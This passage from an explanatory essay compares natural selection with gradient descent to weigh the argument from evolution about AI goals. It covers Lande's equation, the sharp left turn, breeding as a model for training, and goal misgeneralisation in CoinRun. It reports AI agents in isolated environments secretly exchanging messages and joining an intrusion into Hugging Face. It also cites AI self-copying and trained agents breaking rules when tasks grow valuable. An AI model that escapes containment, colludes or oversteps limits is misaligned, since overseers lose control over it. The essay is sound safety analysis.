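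Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether such regularity helps a network solve problems it has not seen. They trained a small network, similar in design to a language model, on division in a number system that wraps around at 97, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks often memorise the training half quickly and learn to solve the other half only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, the network needed a median of 98,000 steps to solve the unseen problems. The best version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000.

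Part of the gain may come from forcing the activity through a narrow channel. In one version of the experiment, a compressing network with fixed random weights still cut the median to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 when the network learned. Either way, the penalty works somewhat like the connection costs that helped simulated gene networks to generalise. Both methods keep the target, so searching without one is not the only way to get orderly representations, though it may be a good one.

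### From pictures to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem as the network trained to draw the skull. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, but a model is trained on both at the same time. The model might therefore develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus, separate from the arithmetic it uses elsewhere.

Their behavioural evidence consists of skills that work in one context and fail in another. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

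Such lapses have other possible explanations. The image generator might add thumbs in a single, general way but represent ape hands poorly. The skull experiment is also a reason not to infer a network's organisation from its output. If a tangled network can produce flawless pictures, GPT-4's correct sums do not show that its arithmetic is unified. By the same reasoning, a few wrong answers do not show that a model is fractured throughout.

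*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points to the opposite conclusion. It compares two ways that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could represent a world made of independent parts. The network could represent every combination of the parts jointly, or it could give each part its own set of directions in the network's activity. With five parts that each need three dimensions, the joint representation takes 3⁵ = 243 dimensions and the separate one takes only 5 × 2 = 10. Gradient descent can therefore favor separate representations when the training data contain many combinations of the same parts, which a single picture of a skull does not.

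## How the update rules of selection and gradient descent compare

In both simulated evolution and network training, a single constant task tended to produce tangled structure, and penalizing complexity made the structure less tangled. One possible reason is that natural selection and gradient descent follow nearly the same mathematical rule, which they do under some conditions. Defenders of the comparison think this similarity supports the argument from evolution, while critics think the shared mathematics is too general to show much.

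### Lande's equation

Biologists predict the evolution of traits that many genes affect, such as height, with an equation from the geneticist Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ lists the population's average value for each trait, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. The selection gradient, β, lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each average. G is a matrix of heritable variation, with the variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. A covariance is positive if genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other. According to the review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, models of this kind assume that each trait follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

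The rule for gradient descent is

Δθ = −η∇L

where θ is the list of parameters, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, and η is the learning rate, the small number that was 0.05 in the one-parameter network. The minus sign is there because training reduces a loss, while selection favours higher fitness. Otherwise the visible difference is that Lande's equation has a matrix where gradient descent has a single number.

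Suppose that selection favours deeper but narrower beaks in a population of finches, with β = (0.5, −0.3) for depth and width. Each trait has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The averages change by

depth: 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.26

width: 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.10

Beaks become wider although selection pushes width down, because most genes that deepen a beak also widen it. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would instead increase depth by 0.5 and reduce width by 0.3. These finches have nine times as much heritable variance in the overall size of the beak (depth plus width) as in its shape (depth minus width), so the population changes mainly in size even though selection acts mainly on shape. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* describes a similar pattern, suggested by the biologist Dolph Schluter from his work on sticklebacks,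 in which populations that have recently begun to diverge tend to evolve in the direction of greatest genetic variation rather than steepest improvement.

The covariance also slows adaptation. For small changes, the gain in log mean fitness is the sum of each trait's change times its selection gradient, here 0.5 × 0.26 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.10. Without the covariance it would be 0.34. Real populations seem to lose less than this. *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies* estimates that genetic correlations reduced the predicted gain in ten bird populations by 28 per cent on average, though the reduction was statistically clear in only four of them. A covariance can also speed adaptation. If it were −0.8 in the finches, the gain would be 0.58.

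*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) treats the matrix as a main difference between many methods of improvement. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction. Newton's method takes longer steps where the surface is straight and shorter ones where it curves sharply. Engineers choose their matrix, but a population has to use the variation it has, and that variation changes. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* describes an experiment on the plant *Brassica rapa* in which selection for height used up so much variation that a prediction based on the later G would have badly underestimated the response. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* points out that even without selection, mutation and chance alter G unpredictably within tens to hundreds of generations.

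The contrast between the finches and the plain gradient step arises partly from comparing traits with parameters. A finch's traits are more like a network's behaviour, and gradient descent can also produce correlated changes in behaviour, because one parameter can affect two behaviours just as one gene can affect two traits. Suppose that a chatbot's warmth equals p and its flattery equals 0.8p + 0.6q, where p and q are parameters. Training pushes warmth up with a strength of 0.5 and flattery down with a strength of 0.3. The push on p is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the push on q is −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18. After a step with a learning rate of 1, warmth has risen by 0.26 and flattery by 0.8 × 0.26 − 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.10, exactly as in the finches.

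### Conditions for an approximate match

Some defenders of the comparison have derived gradient steps from mutation and selection. They imagine a microbe that divides into a perfect copy and a mutant, only one of which has descendants in the long run. The fitter one has the better chance. The average step that successful mutants take then points straight up the fitness slope, provided that:

1. every genome has a fixed fitness, whatever the surroundings or the rivals;
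2. the genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length;
3. mutations are equally likely in every direction;
4. mutations are vanishingly small;
5. only one mutant competes at a time;
6. genomes never exchange genes.

Suppose that fitness rises towards the east and that each mutation moves the genome 0.01 north, south, east or west with equal probability. An eastern mutant beats the unmutated copy 52 per cent of the time, a western one 48 per cent, and a northern or southern one 50 per cent. Of the mutants that win, 26 per cent moved east and 24 per cent moved west, while the moves north and south cancel out. The average step among the winners is therefore only 0.0002 east, so a single step gives very little indication of the slope.

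All six conditions fail to some degree in nature. Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, report that two finch species on one Galápagos island changed several times in body size and beak shape between 1972 and 2001. They found that evolution was predictable in the short term but not in the long term, because the environment kept changing which traits selection favoured. The last two conditions matter less than they seem. In a large population that mixes its genes and never splits into species, a tiny mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or disappears, and the mutations that spread still add up, on average, to a step up the slope.

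Critics of this derivation deny that it shows an equivalence. They point out that the length of a step under selection depends on how strongly a fitness advantage affects the chance of winning, whereas in plain gradient descent it is proportional to the slope. Defenders consider this difference minor because popular training methods such as Adam also rescale their steps. The critics reply that engineers keep inventing such methods because these details matter.

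Critics also object that a population spread over a complicated fitness landscape would soon split into lineages that climb different slopes, which is more like many training runs than one. The derivation assumes that this does not happen. Defenders accept that speciation is a real difference but doubt that it affects what people want to predict about a trained network.

Another objection is that the average step could hardly point anywhere but along the slope, because nothing else in the model has a direction. Almost any method that tries small random changes and favors the better ones would pass the same test. This objection seems right, so the derivation supports only conclusions that hold for local search in general.

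The two processes also differ in their noise. Engineers usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of training examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent, which makes the estimates noisy. If the examples that push one parameter up also push another up, this noise moves the two parameters together, whereas mutations in the evolutionary model move them independently.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, gets closer to this kind of noise by letting the environment, and therefore the fitness slope, vary from one generation to the next, much as batches vary from step to step. He assumes that organisms reproduce asexually, that fitness does not depend on rivals, and that a lineage contains little variation. Its average genotype φ then changes by

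Δφ = σ²∇ln F + ξ

where F is fitness, σ² is the variance within the lineage and ξ is random drift. The variance does the work of a learning rate. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variance, so selection cannot change it at first. If mutation adds a variance of μ² in every generation, the next steps are μ², 2μ² and 3μ² times the slope.

To stop the variance from growing, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the lineage in each generation. This choice adds drift, whose variance must equal μ² minus the change in σ². Narrowing the lineage therefore increases the drift, and the learning rate can never rise by more than μ² in a generation. Engineers, by contrast, can set the learning rate and the noise separately. Grimmer finds that several standard training methods would faithfully simulate evolution if engineers added the right noise, although Adam would also need a change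 to how it carries momentum over from past steps.

His lineages are a bookkeeping device, and the whole population is the sum of many of them, each weighted by the fitness it has accumulated. A single training run therefore corresponds to one lineage, and nothing in the run corresponds to the growth of successful lineages at the expense of others. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic derive a related correspondence for another class of evolutionary algorithms. Grimmer explains that they connect "survival of the flattest" with flat minima in training, which are regions where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly.

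### Evolution strategies

Some engineering methods fall between selection and gradient descent. An evolution strategy, for example, tests random variants of a list of parameters and uses their scores to estimate the slope. It needs no formula for the slope, so it works even when engineers can only try a solution and measure how well it does.

In the one-parameter network, the loss at w = 1 was 16 and its slope was −16. An engineer can instead estimate the slope by testing w = 1.1 and w = 0.9, which give losses of 14.44 and 17.64. Dividing the difference, −3.2, by the distance of 0.2 between the variants gives a slope of −16. With the same learning rate, w moves to 1.8, as it did under gradient descent. With many parameters and random variants, the estimate is rougher.

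If the variants are widely spread, the strategy follows the slope of their average score instead of the slope at one point. A narrow spike in the landscape then has little influence, because few variants land on it. A varied population responds to a smoothed version of its fitness landscape for the same mathematical reason.

One popular strategy, CMA-ES, draws its variants from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best. It also reshapes the distribution to keep plenty of variation in directions where the surface curves little. Frank contrasts this with biology, where strong selection uses up variation in the direction that is raising fitness, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. Grimmer adds that natural mutation does not use information about the fitness landscape. The mutation-prone repeats in the *Pseudomonas* experiment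 qualify this a little, since past selection can affect which mutations are common.

### Selection without a population

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require a population whose members reproduce. An ordinary training run has one network and no offspring, so it does not meet them. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) proposes wider conditions that such a run would meet. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

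His main example is a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which has to show a particular phrase. At one random guess per second, finding the phrase would take about 10²⁵ years. If every correct letter stays in place once found, it takes about ten minutes, using a single lock that never reproduces.

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets his conditions. Random batches make the parameters vary. Poor parameters have steep slopes and change quickly, while good ones have shallow slopes and last. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. He considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, and replies that animal breeding also involves human control and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions.

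The reply is not very convincing. A breeder chooses among animals that already exist, whereas gradient descent never produces the inferior variants. A shallow slope also doesn't always mean good parameters, since a network can get stuck on a plateau where the loss is high. And the category is so wide that it seems to include a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking, since the marble moves at random, stays longest near the bottom and never jumps far. Arthur's conditions help to explain how a process without offspring can reach a very improbable state, but they explain little about what kind of state it will be and nothing about inner goals.

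### What the differences change

Most random mutations don't help, but mutation doesn't need a slope to follow. It can add or remove a whole gene, where there is no slope between present and absent, and a large mutation can cross a gap that small steps could not. Gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, and each step depends only on the slope at the current point. This difference affects which solutions each process can reach.

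Sexual recombination reshuffles genes, so an allele spreads if it does well on average across many combinations, and a pair that works only together, like A with B in the two-gene example, keeps getting separated. A network's parameters stay together throughout training, so gradient descent can adjust them to each other very closely. Recombination also makes it harder for genes to stay in combinations that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. Some genetic elements still spread this way, such as the fruit-fly X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y. Parameters do not copy themselves, so ordinary training has no direct counterpart to this conflict.

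Drift weakens selection's response to small advantages. A single mutant with a 1 per cent advantage usually dies out, whereas gradient descent acts on even a tiny slope at every step. Evolution has the advantage where fitness is flat. Grimmer describes a maze of genotypes in which every corridor is equally fit, the walls are lethal, and higher fitness lies outside. A lineage with a fixed, small variance gets out only by drifting. A whole population also gets out, because mutation spreads it along the corridors. Gradient descent would not move, and random batches would not help if every example had a slope of zero.

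When selection is frequency-dependent, it need not raise mean fitness. In the game of cooperators and defectors, mean fitness always rose with the share of cooperators, yet selection made them rarer. Lande's equation therefore gives the wrong direction if β is the slope of mean fitness. It gives the right one if β measures how individuals' relative fitness varies with their own trait, which is how *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* defines it. When a language model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, its loss doesn't depend on rivals, so small enough steps reduce the loss on that text. Training a system against copies of itself, as was done with AlphaGo, is more like frequency-dependent selection because the results depend on the opponents.

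Gradient descent also gains more information per step than selection does. An animal's number of offspring depends on all its genes together and on luck, so a slightly harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Gradient descent uses a separate slope for each parameter, so it can raise one while lowering its neighbour. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically moves only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points out that evolution also loses information when animals die, because what they learned over billions of steps disappears with them.

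This efficiency should leave fewer accidental by-products in a trained network, but the extra information that gradient descent uses is only about the loss. Even a million exact slopes of the loss cannot show whether a program trained in the red-door mazes should seek doors or red things.

### Claims that transfer without further evidence

Some claims about evolution also apply to gradient descent because they depend only on small steps up a local slope. Both processes can stop at a solution that is not the best one, and where they stop depends on where they started. Both can strengthen a trait that the criterion penalises, at least for a while, if it shares genes or parameters with a trait that the criterion rewards more. And if two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in every situation that occurs, neither process can favour one over the other unless one has some other disadvantage.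 This last claim supports the weak conclusion of the argument from evolution, that a system optimised for X need not pursue X.

The mathematics doesn't show how often a mismatch will occur or how large it will be. Explanations of why humans are indifferent to fitness rely on particular facts, such as that nobody could observe how a habit affected the number of their great-grandchildren. A different learner in a different environment might not face that obstacle. Also, Lande's equation applies to inherited traits, and human genes influence motives largely by building a brain that then learns, whereas training changes a network's parameters directly.

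The update rule also does not determine whether a system will have an inner goal. Biologists use the G matrix to study both finches and eucalyptus trees, and the trees do not compare plans or pursue aims. Gradient descent likewise trains programs that label photographs and ones that play Go. What a system ends up pursuing, if anything, depends on what its genes or parameters control, where selection or training starts, and which situations it covers.

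## What in AI training corresponds to natural selection

Even if natural selection and gradient descent follow similar rules, they may not play the same part in producing a mind. People who compare evolution with AI development have matched up the parts in three ways:

| What selection corresponds to | What a genome corresponds to | What a life corresponds to | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
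| Gradient descent | The trained parameters | The model's use after training | Aims that worked in training may misfire in new conditions |
| The design of the learning system | The training program | A training run | A system's aims come from the data and rewards of its own training |
| Training, with the developer as a breeder | The trained parameters | Testing and use | Systems have the traits developers check for, at least in conditions like those of the checks |

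### A person as a trained model

In the argument from evolution, gradient descent normally corresponds to natural selection, and a trained model corresponds to a person. Training corresponds to life on the savannah, and deployment, when people use the finished model, corresponds to life among supermarkets and contraceptives. A model might acquire an aim that earned rewards in training and later act on it where doing so causes harm, as people do with their taste for sugar.

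Newborn babies are a problem for this mapping. A language model can write and program as soon as its training ends, while a newborn can do almost nothing. The human genome is also too small to store an adult's knowledge and desires. It has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can set up a brain that learns, but learning has to supply most of the detail.

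Gradient descent would correspond more closely to natural selection if AI systems did most of their learning after training. It would then have built a learner, as natural selection did, and the developers' training would not have covered what the system learned later. Language models can already learn new tasks from the text they are given without changing their parameters, but so far most of their knowledge comes from training.

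### A lifetime as a training run

Byrnes and Pope prefer to compare evolution with the design of the learning system, and a person's life with training. On this view, a genome is like the program that engineers write before training, which specifies the network, its learning rule and the events that count as rewards. For example, genes build a brain that finds sweetness rewarding, and a child who tries ice cream then learns to want it.

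This changes what we can conclude from contraception. Defenders of the argument from evolution describe modern people as a system trained in one environment and then moved to another. Pope objects that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because they had similar genes but learned from different experiences from birth. A closer counterpart to a model in new conditions would be someone who grows up in a village and moves to a city as an adult. Such people change many habits, but they don't usually stop loving their families.

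If Pope is right, the gap between human desires and genetic fitness is weak evidence of how far an AI system will depart from its training. Selection could affect desires only by adjusting the conditions in which they form, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Supporters of this mapping add that brains have inspired several successful methods in machine learning, such as networks for recognising images and replaying stored experiences, and they know of no comparable contribution from evolution.

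Critics of Pope argue from the same facts that what a learner ends up wanting depends heavily on the details of its experience, since similar genes can produce a medieval monk or a modern banker. Companies train each new model on new data with new methods, so good results with one model would not guarantee good results with the next.

In a related thought experiment, a demigod designed humans 100,000 years ago to have many descendants. She gave them a powerful ability to learn, pain to keep them from injury and a liking for sweet food, then tested the design on the savannah and left. She would be surprised to find people today avoiding ladders out of superstition, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds from a sofa. Although she understood every reward in her design, she could not predict what people would care about once they had changed their surroundings.

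The demigod resembles a developer whose AI systems work unsupervised for a long time and can invent new technology. She is less like a company that monitors and retrains its systems, because she never came back. Still, her case shows that the weak conclusion of the argument from evolution does not depend on treating gradient descent as natural selection. Learning within a lifetime also provides examples. A child whose parents praise her for good marks may come to love the subject, the praise, or beating her classmates.

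### Culture and the sharp left turn

The choice of mapping also affects the case for Soares's sharp left turn, in which an AI system's abilities outrun its good behaviour. Human technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards. If people correspond to trained models, a trained model might make a similar leap.

In most species, what an individual learns is lost when it dies. Pope attributes the leap in human abilities to culture, which removed this bottleneck by preserving some of what people learn. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of genetic change. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing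 power into one large training run and keep the results. To repeat what happened in evolution, they would have to build an inner learner with no human values in its objective, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process and let it run unsupervised.

Jan Kulveit disputes this history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals already had many ways to pass on more than genes, such as teaching their young, handing down useful microbes and leaving behind structures like beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it, which could support a great deal of learning by imitation. Kulveit asks why animals had not already evolved to make fuller use of these channels if passing on more learning was so valuable.

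He suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of a second evolutionary process. Once ideas and practices spread between brains faster than they disappeared, cultural evolution could search for useful inventions such as fire and language much faster than genetic evolution could. Suppose that a message of only 128 bits gave an ancestor a large advantage. Her species might have been able to transmit far more than that for millions of years before anyone discovered the message. Its discovery would then cause a sudden jump, even though the species could transmit no more than before.

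This is a serious objection to Pope's confidence, but it isn't evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to draw strong lessons from it. He thinks the relation between genetic evolution and brains is a reasonable metaphor for the relation between training and an inner goal-seeking system, but adds that evolution kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every species except humans. He thinks the relation between brains and culture is very different. If culture caused most of the human departure from fitness, the nearest AI counterpart may be a population of systems that exchange ideas and build on them, rather than a single trained model.

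Pope allows that AI could also progress rapidly in two other ways, by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study in advance. His critics reply that both closely resemble culture, since people also improve how they teach one another. Many fast copies of a system that could do a human researcher's work might speed up research by orders of magnitude, even if the system didn't learn a billion times faster than the process that built it.

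The critics also reject Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If humans had developed technology gradually over millions of years while trying to have as many descendants as possible, everyone would count that as evidence against the sharp left turn, so what actually happened must count at least slightly in favour of it. This reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how much weight one historical case deserves when its causes are in dispute.

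### Training as selective breeding

Developers choose what to reward and can change their minds, so some people think breeding is a better comparison than wild evolution. The usual example is dogs, which people bred from wolves partly for how they behaved around humans. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. On this view, it doesn't matter that dogs do not pursue genetic fitness, because the breeders were selecting for something else and largely got it.

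Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use a similar comparison in *The Selfish Machine* to answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Dog breeding also meets them, yet owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, so they cannot show that selection will favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop, copy and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and could select AI systems to kill.

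In one hopeful version of the argument, humans are bred to be friendly and to accept correction. They would quite likely show both traits across the range of situations people face now. If the cleverest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, it might fail only once the humans being bred had abilities far beyond those of any living person. In this version the programme still fails eventually, but there is much more time for useful work than if an AI system turned on its makers as soon as it was capable enough.

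Critics of the breeding comparison doubt that docility would last outside the conditions bred for. Dogs have never had the power to rearrange the world, and a superintelligent dog might love people but still prefer to replace them with ideal owners who threw sticks all day. Breeding also affects only traits that the selector notices, and developers can select only against faults that they can detect. Similarly, tigers faced little pressure from deer to be any colour other than orange, because deer have trouble telling orange from green, although the coat is conspicuous to humans.

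Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make the same objection about testing. Testers mostly have to judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, so they can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million, testers who try 100,000 conversations have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. In a billion conversations with users, the model would do something disastrous in about 1,000.

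Defenders of breeding as a model for training reply that developers have far more control than breeders, who have to wait for useful mutations. Developers can supply billions of examples, and networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit those examples, so behaviour that nobody checks does not vary completely at random. This should make training more predictable than breeding, but a network may still learn the wrong simple pattern, like the maze program that seeks red things instead of doors.

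Another difference is that breeders have rarely selected animals for intelligence that could rival their own. Müller and colleagues argued in an earlier paper that selection for cognitive ability will close the gap in intelligence that lets people control AI systems. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. But chess computers only choose moves on a board, and breaking out of a computer system cannot help them win. Agents that work on real computers are a better test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that capable systems can be hard to contain while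 they are pursuing a task, even without a desire for dominance.

The comparison also stops working if people lose control of reproduction. Like the moths that mated before the breeder inspected them, AI systems that copied themselves without permission, varied and competed for computers would be selected for evading their former owners. Boudry agrees that this would be dangerous. *Reply to Boudry* cites work in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, though self-copying alone is not evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a system has become able to evolve.

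Anyone can modify and copy a model whose parameters are public, so Müller and colleagues think the result looks more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that farmers have never needed a central plan, since thousands of people with different tastes produced the medieval varieties of crops. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped domestication, explains that many have returned to the wild even though domestication often makes it harder for them to live there.

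### One loss and many signals

Critics of the argument from evolution often contrast the single, fixed loss of a neural network with the many changing pressures of natural selection. The contrast suits a program that learns to classify a fixed set of pictures. It does not suit a modern language model, which developers typically train in several stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, by one formula throughout. But the text includes recipes, quarrels and computer code, and each pushes the parameters in a different direction.
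2. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers. People also compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely.
3. In some methods, an AI system makes many of the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, gives it written principles to judge by.
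4. Reinforcement learning on many separate tasks rewards results that a program can often check, such as the right answer to a sum or code that passes its tests.

Companies differ in how they order and mix these stages, and they do not publish all the details. Each training step still reduces a single number, but what goes into that number changes during training. A blunt but correct answer might score well for accuracy and badly with a reward model trained on people's preferences.

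The usual contrast may even be backwards. The many pressures on human ancestors could always be measured by their effect on reproduction. A language model's developers change the criterion itself between stages of training, and there is no natural unit for comparing better text prediction with user approval. Engineers decide how much each counts when they set the amount of training and the weights on different rewards.

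Earlier stages also continue to affect the result. Reinforcement learning from human preferences often includes a penalty for moving too far from the model from the previous stage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the ideal solution for a choice between two actions. The odds of an action equal its odds in the earlier model multiplied by e^(γd), where d is how much more reward the action earns than the alternative and γ is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty.

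Suppose that a new reward favours finishing a task over following a rule by d = 1, and that γ is 3. The odds of breaking the rule then grow by a factor of about 20. A model that broke the rule 10 per cent of the time before this stage will break it 69 per cent of the time afterwards, and one that started at 50 per cent will reach 95 per cent. Both were trained on the same final reward, but they behave differently because of their history, so knowing only the last loss function is not enough to predict the behaviour of either one.

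The hope that a fixed criterion will produce a matching aim is less relevant to language models, because their training criterion is not fixed. Predictions that a model will pursue a distorted version of its one objective are also weaker, because training uses a mixture of signals. That mixture could produce a mixture of drives, as happened in humans, or a general disposition that does fairly well on all the signals.

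### Copies that face the same judgement

Brennan and colleagues study how selection would resolve a conflict between two such signals. In their model, a lineage consists of many copies of an agent, and each copy must either finish its task or follow a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took that action each leave a fixed number of offspring, and the others leave none.

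Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, 80 per cent. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average.

If a share f of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves two, the lineage grows by a factor of 2f in a task generation and 2(1 − f) in a conduct generation. The average logarithm of its growth is

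ln 2 + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f),

which is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage divides its behaviour in the same proportions as the rewards:

| Share choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 99% | 79.4% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction at the first conduct generation |

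A copy in the fastest-growing lineage succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Mixing choices lowers each copy's success rate but protects the lineage, as a mixed portfolio protects an investor. If each copy were judged independently, some would succeed in every generation, so the lineage would not need this protection and always choosing the task would be best.

Whether AI training has the same effect depends on what it rewards. Apart from the constant, the growth formula is the usual loss for predicting text with its sign reversed. If a word comes next in 80 per cent of similar passages, a model minimises its loss by giving that word a probability of 80 per cent. By contrast, reinforcement learning that scores each action separately favours always taking the action that is rewarded more often. Brennan and colleagues found this difference in small neural networks. A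 network that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on its whole history, came close to matching the proportions of the rewards. Networks that learned to repeat their own successful actions moved towards always choosing the more frequently rewarded action.

Their model also shows a risk in adding up rewards with fixed weights. If the task's value affects the agent's choice at all, a valuable enough task will make the agent break a rule that people never want broken. In one of their examples, humans never approve of the task when the harm has a value of 2.5, but an agent with the best-fitting fixed weights chooses it more often than not once the task's value exceeds 3.4.

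### Later training for the task alone

An agent can avoid this problem by learning how often people reward each action in each kind of situation. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation and ask how long it lasts if developers later train the agent in an environment that rewards only finished tasks.

Their simplest learner counts rewards, starting as if it had seen one of each kind. In a situation where people have rewarded conduct 100 times, it chooses the task with probability 1/102, or about 1 per cent. After n further occasions in the task-only environment, the probability is (1 + n)/(102 + n), which reaches one half when n is 100. It therefore takes as much bad training to undo the agent's disposition as it took good training to form it.

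The first violation comes long before the disposition reverses. If an evaluator checks one decision on each occasion, a violation becomes more likely than not within 12 occasions. After 1,000 occasions of earlier training, the disposition takes another 1,000 to reverse, but a first violation becomes more likely than not within 37. Thorough early training protects the general disposition much better than it prevents an occasional failure, so the general disposition is the wrong thing to measure where a single failure would be disastrous.

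An agent's memory also affects how long the effects of its earlier training last. An agent that moves its disposition a tenth of the way towards each new result will reverse within seven task-only occasions, however long its earlier training. Among the small networks, one that predicted rewards and kept practising on its whole history broke the rule about 12 per cent of the time after 21 task-only occasions per situation. Similar networks that learned only from their newest observation broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four such occasions. Developers who add a task-only stage at the end of training therefore have a reason to keep rewarding good conduct during it.

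A permanent ban on an action would remain in place even if it was a mistake. If people sometimes want the banned action, a lineage that never takes it dies out the first time they reward it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, add that when selection acts on AI systems, helpful behaviour persists only if people direct their support specifically to well-behaved systems and those systems continue to depend on that support.

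These results rely on strong assumptions. The best division of behaviour is different if unsuccessful copies can survive, or if only some of the risk is common to all copies. For example, if a generation's reward is common to all copies only half the time, 88 per cent of them should choose the task. An ordinary training run adjusts one set of parameters and does not kill off copies, so the result about lineages applies more directly to companies and users who keep some versions of an agent and drop others. The agents in the model cannot ask for advice or deceive the people who judge them. Success in the model is whatever the environment rewards, including flattery if people reward it.

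Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models follow the same patterns and propose an experiment on a model with public parameters. Researchers would train the model first with human judgements of its conduct and then for task completion alone, and repeat the training in the opposite order. They would then make the tasks more valuable, without changing the rules or the harm from breaking them, and check whether the model breaks the rules more often.

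## What trained networks generalise from their training signals

To find out what a network has learned from a training signal, developers can test it in situations where the possible lessons lead to different behaviour. Researchers who do this have found narrow rules, general concepts and aims that carry over to new surroundings. The general concepts and aims were often not the ones anyone intended.

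### Coins, mazes and clock arithmetic

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a wide variety of levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

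Success rates can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The first agent might have done better because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

In an experiment similar to the maze with red doors, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the design of the network or the way it learned. In a third game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely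 collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

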